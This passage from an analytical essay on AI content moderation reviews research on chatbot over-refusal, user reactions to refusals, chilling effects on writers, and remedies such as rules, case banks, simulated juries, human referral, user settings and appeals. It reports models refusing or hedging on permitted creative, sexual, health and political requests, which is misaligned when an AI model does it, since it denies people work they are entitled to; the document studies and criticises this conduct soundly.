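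The automatic judges were nearly as accurate as human experts, but they passed 16 per cent of harmful prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the rewritten prompts were harmful, about 1.8 per cent of those that passed would be. Out of 80,000 prompts, that would be about 1,440, which is more than the hard set contains. The hard set was chosen from prompts that models had refused, and models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so the judges' mistakes could be concentrated there. Some of the "over-refusals" in the hard set may therefore be correct refusals.

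Scores also depend heavily on which prompts researchers choose. Llama 3 8B refused 69.3 per cent of the hard set. A later audit, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), found that the same model refused only 11.12 per cent of harmless OR-Bench prompts. Neither figure estimates how often the model would refuse an ordinary user.

### Whether safety requires over-refusal

Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusal rates on harmful prompts and on safe ones, which suggests that when companies make models safer, they also make them refuse more safe prompts. When they told GPT-3.5 to be helpful and safe, its refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and about 55 points on safe ones.

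Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.80 per cent of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16 per cent of harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.70 per cent of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 11.70 per cent of the harmful ones.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because they tested different models and measured different things. Cui and colleagues counted whether a model refused a harmful prompt, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted whether its answer was unsafe, so a model could do well in the later study by answering a harmful prompt carefully. Together the results suggest that making a model more cautious can increase refusals of both harmful and permitted requests, but that a better-trained model can avoid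 many of the latter. This is consistent with the 5 per cent calculation, because a model that separates permitted from forbidden requests more accurately will place fewer permitted requests above the threshold, even if the relative weight given to each kind of error stays the same.

### Sexual, artistic and health requests

OR-Bench reports its categories separately, so it offers some evidence on sexual content. It has no category for health in general, but the self-harm category includes questions about injuries. The table shows the percentage of hard prompts that some of the tested models refused. The developers have since replaced all of these models.

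| Model | Sexual | Self-harm | All ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 39.2 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.1 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.3 | 79.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o (original release) | 0.0 | 13.0 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.0 | 17.5 | 6.0 |
| Mistral Large | 0.0 | 14.4 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 53.1 | 43.4 | 46.9 |

Most of these models refused sexual prompts less often than prompts in general. That doesn't mean they judged sexual prompts better, since Mistral's models also accepted more than half of the harmful ones. The result is also little evidence of how the models treat novelists' requests, because Cui and colleagues told Mixtral not to present the prompts as fiction. The instruction was meant to stop Mixtral from making harmful requests look safe by setting them in a film, but it also removed most of the literary requests that a taste-based standard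 has to deal with.

Newer benchmarks come closer to those requests. *SafePyramid* (2026), which tests whether models can follow a policy placed in the prompt, lists an intimate scene that is "sensual but not pornographic", sexual health material for a high school class, and the boundary between artistic nudity and explicit content. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced multi-turn tests. In one example, a model helps a user learn a language and then refuses a harmless request that follows from the same exercise. Such tests matter for fiction because a novelist may spend an hour on a chapter before reaching a sex scene.

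Companies' own figures on over-refusal can differ from the results of outside tests. In June 2026 Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on requests relating to its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that one outside tester found Fable 5 refusing nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester found that the model passed about 8 per cent of tasks, mostly science questions, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. These accounts can both be accurate because they cover different requests and Anthropic had special safeguards for dangerous science.

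Testers may also get different answers from those the public gets. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both their public chat pages and their developer interfaces. GPT-4o, used as a judge, classified 18 per cent of replies on the chat pages as moderated, compared with 9 per cent through Gemini's developer interface and 13 per cent through ChatGPT's. With Claude as the judge, the chat pages were 7 and 15.6 times as restrictive as the developer interfaces. The chat pages were more restrictive under both judges, but the size of the difference varied greatly. Most refusal benchmarks use the developer interfaces, so they may understate the restrictions ordinary users encounter.

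### The Future of Free Speech reviews

The clearest evidence of change over time concerns political speech. In February 2024, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for freedom of expression, published *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*. The report compared chatbot policies on hate speech and false information with international human rights law, which does not bind private companies, and found that the policies fell short.

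Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) repeated the exercise with eight models and 64 lawful but controversial prompts. Twenty-four prompts asked for arguments, for example about whether transgender athletes should compete in women's tournaments. The other 40 asked for Facebook posts promoting a view. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model accepted in August and September 2025.

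| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts | Company's 2024 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Llama 4 | 100 | 93 | 95 | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100 | 93 | 95 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 85 | 91 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 68 | 80 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79 | 80 | 80 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 58 | 73 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 75 | 40 | 53 | – |

Models from the three companies tested in both years became less likely to refuse, although the 2025 test used more prompts and sent each one only once. Six of the eight models accepted every request for arguments, so the only requests they refused were for persuasive writing.

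The written policies had improved less. None of the seven companies with policies on hate speech and false information explained which legitimate aim its restrictions served. DeepSeek prohibited "vulgar" and "offensive" content without defining either word. Google prohibited "sexually explicit" activities but said it might make exceptions for art or education, which Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues considered too unclear to guide users. A novelist could not tell from Google's policy what would make a brothel scene acceptable.

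### Warnings and hedging

Lower refusal rates may overstate how much freedom users have gained if a model now adds warnings or gives vague answers instead. In 2023, XSTest treated partial refusal as a separate fault because some models called a harmless question dangerous and then answered it. Companies have since encouraged answers between full compliance and refusal. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues describe OpenAI's "safe completions", which are meant to reduce outright refusals, and an Anthropic test in which Claude Sonnet 4 more often answered ambiguous requests with general information. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about the purpose of a potentially harmful request earlier in the conversation than its predecessor did.

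Yu and colleagues found that models almost never refused to discuss a book but often attached warnings. They also recorded hedges such as "depends on" and "consider whether". These findings don't show that warnings replaced refusals. To establish that, researchers would have to send the same requests to successive versions of a model and check whether later versions gave warnings where earlier ones had refused.

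*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment with about 480 people, found that flat refusals produced the worst reactions and partial compliance the mildest. But an answer that annoys people less could still change what they do. A parent who reads that a novel contains "mature content" may decide not to borrow it. That is an informed choice if the warning is accurate, but if the model automatically attaches it to any controversial title, the warning discourages reading for no good reason. The parent is also less likely to challenge a warning than a refusal, because the model appears to have been helpful. An experiment could measure the warning's effect by randomly including or omitting it and comparing how many people borrow the book in each case.

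### What users do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the randomness of language models to study how users react to refusals. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so chance partly determines which users are refused. In one example, two users asked the model Vicuna, in identical words, for a violent speech by a gangster. One user left after Vicuna refused, while the other got an answer and continued the conversation.

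Kireyev compared thousands of such conversations from two public collections, adjusting for how risky each prompt was. The data were good enough for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment matters because people who send risky prompts often leave early whatever the answer. For the model Koala, users who met a refusal were 21 points less likely to continue before the adjustment but only 3 points less likely after it, a gap that could have been chance.

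Among GPT-3.5 users who sent mostly risky prompts, 78 per cent of written replies to a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Of all their follow-up messages, 41 per cent were blank, which made the model try again. Refusing lost GPT-4o 7.6 points among general users and 2.9 points in the group chosen for risky prompts. A refusal may therefore discourage a casual user with one borderline question more than a determined user with many.

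These figures measure users' immediate reactions, not a chilling effect. Someone who leaves may have switched to another chatbot, started again with different wording or lost interest. The logs also leave out anyone who expected a refusal and never asked. Many users in these collections were enthusiasts testing the models, so Kireyev warns against applying the figures to ordinary consumer products.

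Other evidence comes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where users send a prompt to two models and choose the better answer. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons and separated refusals on ethical grounds from technical ones. According to Kireyev, Pasch found that an ethical refusal reduced a model's chance of winning from 36 to 8 per cent.

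In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used LMArena data to jointly model whether users send a risky prompt and which model's answer they prefer. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, so weaker models with downloadable weights won some of the risky prompts. Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that requiring the same moderation policy for every model could increase the market share of proprietary models, since users would have less reason to choose a weaker one.

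### Whether refusals chill speech

None of these studies observed a writer, teacher or patient giving up on something they wanted to write or ask. The closest evidence about creative work shows people repeating or changing their requests instead of abandoning them. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Fable 5 refused four harmless creative prompts after classifying them as "violative cyber content". The testers got some requests through by repeating them, and others by adding that the content was fictitious. But they needed answers to complete their test, so they had more reason to persist than most users.

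Artists can also respond by making the restriction their subject. *World Simulator* (2026), a project involving queer erotica, points out that companies promote video models as simulators of the world while preventing them from depicting sex.

Users' ability to switch tools partly answers the chilling argument, and the LMArena results support this, since people did choose more permissive models. But LMArena users can compare two answers side by side without any extra effort, whereas a novelist using one chatbot has to find another and may get worse prose from it. A pupil whose school provides a single chatbot may have no alternative. Switching also helps only people who realize that another company's standard is different, and a flat refusal gives them little reason to think so.

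A second reply is that a refusal is not a punishment. This matters greatly on Schauer's account, because the bookseller avoids borderline books for fear of a large loss. If asking takes a minute and a good answer saves an hour, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above about 1 in 60. Ordinary refusals should therefore chill far less speech than obscenity prosecutions do. The Texas library removals are closer to Schauer's case, because school staff feared for their jobs.

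But fear of loss may not be the only cause of chilling. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, argues that theories based on deterrence have limits and proposes one based on social conformity. On this view, a refusal can discourage someone by suggesting that other people disapprove of the request. If a teenager asks a frank question about contraception and is told the subject is inappropriate, they have lost only a minute, but they may be too embarrassed to ask a doctor. This is plausible, but testing it would require data on what people do after a refusal, which refusal rates don't provide.

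Companies can also reply that they have loosened their rules, and the acceptance rates for political prompts and OpenAI's plan to allow erotica support them. However, a looser rule helps only users who learn about it. ChatGPT was slow to reflect OpenAI's plan, and Dai and colleagues detected unannounced changes in OpenAI's refusals. Greater openness on one subject also doesn't guarantee openness on another. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found in 2026 that leading models were significantly less likely to criticize governments that restrict free expression.

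A direct test of chilling effects would track what people write after a refusal. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of novelists to a chatbot that refuses some permitted love scenes, and the other half to one that writes them. A month later, they could compare chapters that both groups had written without help. If the chapters were equally frank, the refusals would have wasted some of the first group's time but not chilled its writing.

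## Ways to make the decisions more predictable and fair

If novelists can predict which love scenes a chatbot will write, they have little reason to give up on scenes it would allow. The most direct way to make decisions predictable is to replace the standard with a rule. Other remedies keep the standard but change who interprets it, how they interpret it, or what happens after a mistake.

### Replacing the standard with rules

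In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats the choice between rules and standards largely as a question of when to decide what the law requires. With a rule, lawmakers decide before people act, while a standard leaves the decision to a judge afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but they are easier for people to learn and for officials to apply. They therefore tend to be the better choice when the same kind of case comes up often.

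Suppose a platform spends $100,000 turning "no gratuitous nudity" into detailed rules, which reduce the cost of each decision from $1.00 to $0.50. The rules pay for themselves after 200,000 decisions. A large platform would soon reach that number, but a court that hears a few obscenity appeals a year never would. This calculation leaves out the cost of mistakes. If the rules also cause wrong removals that cost users an average of $0.60 per decision, they produce a net loss of $0.10 per decision, and the total loss grows with volume.

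Meta's ban on visible female nipples shows how a simple rule can lead to bad decisions. The ban is easy to check when the person's sex is clear, but on its own it would remove a photograph of breast cancer symptoms and leave up a degrading picture of a woman whose nipples are covered. Meta therefore added exceptions, which the Oversight Board says include protests, childbirth, breast cancer awareness and top surgery (chest surgery as part of a gender transition). In some contexts, moderators had to assess how much scarring was visible and what kind, and the Board called the policy "unworkable in practice".

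Each exception to Meta's nudity policy prevented some bad results but required more judgment from the moderator. The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) still recommended a policy with clear criteria that respect human rights standards. Clear wording doesn't guarantee correct enforcement, however. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Gender identity and nudity* (2024) notes that Meta acknowledged the removal in that case was an enforcement error.

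In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, the legal scholars Casey and Niblett (2017) predict that machines will remove the need to choose between rules and standards by making possible a new form of law, the micro-directive. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into simple commands covering every possible situation. A person facing a legal choice would receive only the command that applied. Schneier on Security's *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (2023) gives copyright takedown notices as a current example. For the novelist, a micro-directive might be "cut the second paragraph and the scene is allowed".

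A system that told people in advance what a standard allows would give them excellent notice, but it would need a precise goal. A system designed only to minimize offence would forbid every love scene, just as one designed only to minimize road accidents would set the speed limit at zero. Someone has to decide how much offence a good novel justifies, and the terms "patently offensive" and "serious value" leave that judgment open. The system could instead predict what past judges would have decided, but it would repeat any bias they shared. *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* urges lawmakers and regulators to be cautious about coding legal obligations into software.

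Micro-directives might still work well for the parts of a policy that depend on facts, such as a character's age. For the parts that depend on judgment, a command such as "cut the second paragraph" would make a disputable opinion look like a technical requirement. Justice Brennan rejected a plain rule against sexual depictions because it would have banned far too much, and a set of precise commands could also ban far too much if its goal were wrong.

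### Interpreting the standard through past decisions

Courts make vague words more predictable by explaining them in case after case. A company can do something similar with a case bank, a collection of past items with the verdict on each and, ideally, the reasons for it. A person or model deciding a new case can then compare it with the old ones.

In *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) used published court rulings to generate explanations of 16 vague terms in Chinese law. One was "dwelling", which matters because theft from a dwelling usually carries a heavier sentence than ordinary theft. For each term, their program found rulings that used it, kept those in which the court explained why the term did or didn't apply, and extracted the explanations. A language model then turned these into a short guide with an analysis, examples of where the term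 does and doesn't apply, and advice on using discretion.

To test the guides, the researchers gave models the facts of new cases without the courts' reasoning and asked whether the term applied. In one case, a client stole from a prostitute's home after a transaction there. The court held that the home was not a "dwelling" for this purpose because it was a place of business. Without a guide, the larger of two Qwen 2.5 models wrongly classified the home as a dwelling, but with the guide the model gave the court's answer and similar reasons.

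Across all the terms, the model was right 71.4 per cent of the time without a guide, 72.1 per cent with explanations written by legal professionals, and 75.0 per cent with the program's guides. The term applied in about two-thirds of the test cases, so always answering yes would have scored about 67 per cent. The program's guides nearly doubled the model's small advantage over that baseline, but it still got a quarter of the cases wrong.

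Removing the examples from the guides reduced performance more than removing the analysis or the advice. Among the rulings with detailed explanations, those in which the term applied outnumbered those in which it didn't by more than ten to one, possibly because prosecutors bring strong cases to court. Luo and colleagues left out many of the rulings in which the term applied so that the model would get examples of both outcomes. A platform would face the same problem if it kept careful records of posts it removed but not of similar posts it allowed.

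"Dwelling" is also easier to explain than "indecent", because courts can point to facts such as who lives in a building and what they do there. From a case bank of FCC rulings, a model would learn that "bullshit" was patently offensive and "dickhead" was not, but it wouldn't get a usable reason for the difference. In the Bluesky study, models did worse with the most similar past cases than with typical ones, which suggests that more precedent isn't always better.

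*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows from the methods courts use to read statutes. Five models judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, such as a duty to "minimize overall threats to humanity". For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

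The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the verdicts is "complies" and the rest are "violates", the entropy is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the verdicts split evenly. When four models agree and one dissents, it is about 0.72.

To reduce disagreement, the researchers first told all five models to use the same method of interpretation. They tried 12 methods, including a narrow reading that stays close to the text and a broad one that follows its purpose. For the five principles that had divided the models most, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models received no method at all. A company could adopt this remedy simply by adding an instruction to the prompt. But not every method helped with every principle, so the company would have to test which instruction worked for each part of its policy.

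Their second remedy was to rewrite the principles. One model proposed new wordings, and another judged conversations under each wording using 12 different methods of interpretation. The researchers kept wordings that reduced disagreement. They did this for five principles and tested the results on 5,000 new conversations.

| Original wording (shortened) | Entropy | Revised wording (shortened) | Entropy |
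|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone torture or cruelty | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy and reputation | 0.345 | Do not infringe anyone's privacy or reputation | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | Contain nothing that violates these freedoms | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.033 |
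| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.016 |

The average fell from about 0.34 to 0.04, but this doesn't show that different models would agree, because all the verdicts on a wording came from one model under different instructions. Some rewrites may have made the duty easier to meet. A strict reader could fail a reply about baking bread because it does nothing to "discourage and oppose" torture, but nobody would say that it promotes torture. Most of the seven people who checked the selected rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgments may still differ from what the rule's author intended.

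The same thing could happen to a taste-based standard. A program designed to increase agreement might replace "no patently offensive scenes" with "no named sexual organs". This would nearly eliminate disagreement, but it would turn the standard into a bad rule. A case bank can have the same effect if moderators keep citing one decision about a named organ. Courts sometimes forbid lower courts to turn a standard into rules. *Rules Against Rulification* argues that this helps decisions fit the circumstances but promotes "apparent, but not actual, uniformity", because judges recite the same test and apply it differently.

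### Simulating a chosen jury

Past decisions give little guidance when the people who made them disagreed. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, designed a classifier whose operator must choose whose opinions count. Their software works in five steps:

1. The operator describes who should fill each of 12 seats, for example six women and six men. A seat can combine several characteristics, such as race, sex and politics.
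2. The software randomly selects matching people from those who labelled the training data.
3. A model predicts how each of the 12 would rate the new item. Like a film recommendation service, it uses the person's earlier ratings as well as those of similar people.
4. The software averages the 12 predicted ratings and compares the average with a threshold.
5. It repeats the selection, 100 times in the main tests, and uses the median of the averages. The operator can also see how many juries reached each verdict and the smallest change in the seats that would reverse it.

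The researchers tested the system on toxic comments, not sexual material. In their dataset, 17,280 people rated 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with five ratings per comment. The system's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that predicts one rating per comment for everyone. The ordinary classifier was especially inaccurate for Black labellers, with an average error of 1.12 points, compared with 0.65 for the system.

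A version given people's groups but not their individual histories had an error of 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning about individuals, which should reduce the risk of stereotyping. Learning about individuals also distinguishes Jury Learning from asking a language model to imagine a community, since models' answers tend to vary less than people's.

For the average rating of ten real people, the error was 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier. Because the threshold for "toxic" was 1, an error of that size could easily reverse the verdict on a comment with an average rating of 0.9, though it wouldn't matter for one with an average rating of 3.

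The researchers then asked moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch communities to choose juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people among the original labellers, and they changed an average of 13.6 per cent of the ordinary classifier's verdicts. The human labellers had also disagreed more about the comments whose verdicts changed. However, the juries' verdicts were predicted with a different method from the ordinary classifier's, so the choice of jurors may explain only part of these changes.

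The mix of people on a jury can decide a borderline case. Suppose 80 per cent of older readers and 30 per cent of younger readers find the brothel scene offensive. On a jury of nine older and three younger people, an average of 67.5 per cent would object. With three older and nine younger people, the average would be 42.5 per cent. An operator who knew these figures could pick a mix that produced the verdict they wanted.

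In Jury Learning, the operator chooses the jury alone unless the company gives other people a role, whereas in an American court no single person chooses the jury and both sides can object to its members. All 18 moderators in the study were under 35, so even well-meant choices of jurors reflected a narrow group's idea of fairness. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders test alternatives. They also warn that a platform could use a simulated jury to avoid blame for its own decisions.

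Who should be on the panel depends on the legal or policy question. For *Miller*'s "average person", the panel should match the community, and giving extra seats to people whom a scene might offend would change the standard. For serious literary value, a panel of informed readers would make more sense.

### Sending borderline cases to people

A system can also abstain from a verdict and pass the case to a person. Disagreement among several models is one possible reason to abstain. For example, a company could allow a scene if three models all allow it, and send it to a reviewer if they disagree.

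This works well only if the models make different mistakes. The table uses 1,000 invented clear cases and three models that are each right 90 per cent of the time. In the second column of figures, all three models get the same 50 cases wrong, and each model's other 50 errors are independent.

| Outcome | All errors independent | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three models right | 729 | 808 |
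| Models disagree, so a person decides | 270 | 142 |
| All three models wrong | 1 | 50 |

When the models make the same errors, the company pays for far fewer reviews and the models appear more reliable, but 50 mistakes get through instead of one. The company can't detect this from the disagreements alone, so it also needs people to review a random sample of the cases on which the models agreed.

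Some evidence suggests that different models share tendencies in how they interpret rules. All five models tested by He and colleagues tended to read principles broadly when they had no instructions. All four commercial models tested by Tu and colleagues tended to err towards rigid readings of the law. Neither result shows that the models made mistakes on the same cases, but a shared tendency makes this more likely.

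A vague policy can also produce too many referrals. For the 20 principles that divided He and colleagues' panel most often, referring every disagreement would send more than half of the conversations to people. The company could refer only close splits, such as three models to two, but it would then miss cases where the one model that disagreed was right.

Meta has referred some breast cancer posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically. In July 2021 it improved Instagram's detection of text indicating that a picture was about breast cancer. Meta reports that in 30 days of early 2023 this change sent reviewers an additional 2,500 items that its systems would previously have removed. If each review took two minutes, that would add about 83 hours of work a month, which is little for a company of Meta's size. A reviewer may still remove an item, but the user gets a chance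 of keeping it up that automatic removal would not give.

Human review helps less when people also find the case borderline. In the Bluesky study, two reviewers often disagreed about which model had made the better decision. A company therefore needs a published default for when its reviewers disagree. For fiction about sex between adults, allowing it would be a reasonable default, since the harm from a wrong approval is usually small. Reviewing private conversations also has drawbacks that reviewing public posts does not. The novelist may have to wait, and a stranger may read the draft.

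### Letting users or communities choose the level

Some disagreements about taste don't need a common answer. If one reader accepts the bedroom scene up to version 6 and another up to version 16, a chatbot can let each choose a limit. A school can choose a stricter limit for its pupils, and a forum for erotic fiction can choose a more permissive one. Whoever chooses the limit bears most of the consequences, so this is a better way to decide whose taste should count than using a national average.

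The levels still need definitions. "Mild", "moderate" and "explicit" are vague standards too, and a user who selects "moderate" can't tell where version 9 belongs. Gemma and Qwen often disagreed about whether a Bluesky post was "sexual" or "porn", so a user who hid only "porn" would see different posts depending on the model. Short examples at each level would give users a clearer idea of what it covers. A community could write its own policy instead, but the model would then have to follow it, and the moderation models built to accept custom policies did this poorly in the Bluesky study.

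User settings work best for material that only the user sees. They can't determine what belongs on a public page, and an adult's preferences don't justify making sexual images of someone without their consent. The default level also matters, because many people never change their settings.

Permissive levels usually require an age check, and age checks also make mistakes. Suppose a service has 9,000 adult users and 1,000 users under 18, and its check misclassifies 5 per cent of each group. It will deny 450 adults access and admit 50 minors. A stricter check might admit fewer minors but reject more adults, especially those who look young or have no identity documents. Some adults will also forgo access because they don't want the check to leave a record linking their name to erotic fiction.

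### Reasons, appeals and published error rates

All of these methods will still produce mistakes. He et al. point out that legal systems use appeal courts to control how judges interpret the law, but the methods companies use to train models on written principles lack a comparable safeguard.

The breast cancer case shows why appeals are useful and how they can fail. The user appealed after the classifier removed the post. But according to the decision in CYRILLA, Facebook had said publicly that it couldn't always offer appeals because it temporarily had fewer reviewers. Facebook restored the post only after the Oversight Board selected the case. In February 2021, Meta committed to act on three of the Board's recommendations and was still considering three others. The improved detection followed that July, so one appeal helped many users who had never complained.

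An appeal does little good if the same model rereads the same text under the same instructions, because a consistent model will make the same mistake again. The user should be able to add context, such as the purpose of a photograph, and a different reviewer should decide the appeal.

Giving reasons for a decision makes appeals easier if the reasons identify something the user can check or change. "This scene is too explicit" gives a novelist little idea what to change. "The third paragraph describes genital contact in detail" is more useful, but a model can write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its decision. The company can test the reason by removing the detail and submitting the scene again. If the model still refuses, the stated reason was incomplete or wrong.

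Companies should also publish error rates, which they can't calculate from appeal statistics. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. Of the users whose posts it wrongly removed, 40 per cent appeal, as do 2 per cent of the others, and the platform decides every appeal correctly. It receives 580 appeals and restores 400 posts. It could accurately report that 69 per cent of appeals succeeded, or that it restored 4 per cent of the posts it removed, but its error rate is 10 per cent.

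A random sample avoids this problem. If independent reviewers checked 400 randomly chosen removals, they could estimate the error rate to within about 3 percentage points. The company would need a separate sample of allowed posts to find violations it missed. It would also need enough posts about each group that comply with the policy to compare how often it wrongly blocks them. Reviewers should record borderline cases separately to measure how often the policy gives no clear answer.

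### How the remedies compare

The table compares the remedies on notice (how well people can predict decisions), even-handedness (whether like cases are treated alike), and context (whether decisions consider purpose and setting). The judgments are based partly on reasoning because the experiments on interpretation and simulated juries used other material, such as criminal cases and toxic comments.

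| Remedy | Notice | Even-handedness | Context | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Strong if short and public | Strong in application, but the rule may be unfair | Weak | Bad results and multiplying exceptions |
| Past decisions | Good if users can read them | Depends on the quality of the decisions | Good | Collecting, balancing and updating cases |
| Chosen jury | Weak unless the seats are public | Depends on who chooses | Moderate | Ratings and personal data from many people |
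| Referral to people | Weak without a published default | Good only where models make different mistakes | Strong if reviewers have time | Staff, delay and loss of privacy |
| User or local settings | Good if each level has examples | Equal choice, but labelling errors remain | Moderate | Age checks and more versions to test |
| Reasons, appeals and error rates | Improves as decisions accumulate | Can reveal and correct unequal errors | Strong on appeal | Reviewers and regular audits |

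Some of these methods work especially well together. Published appeal decisions can become the examples in a case bank, and random audits can find the errors that a panel of models shares. Other methods conflict. If a company offers five levels of explicitness, a decision at one level may be a poor precedent for another, so each level needs its own examples and a separately measured error rate. A small company may do better with two well-tested levels than with five that its model can't reliably tell apart.
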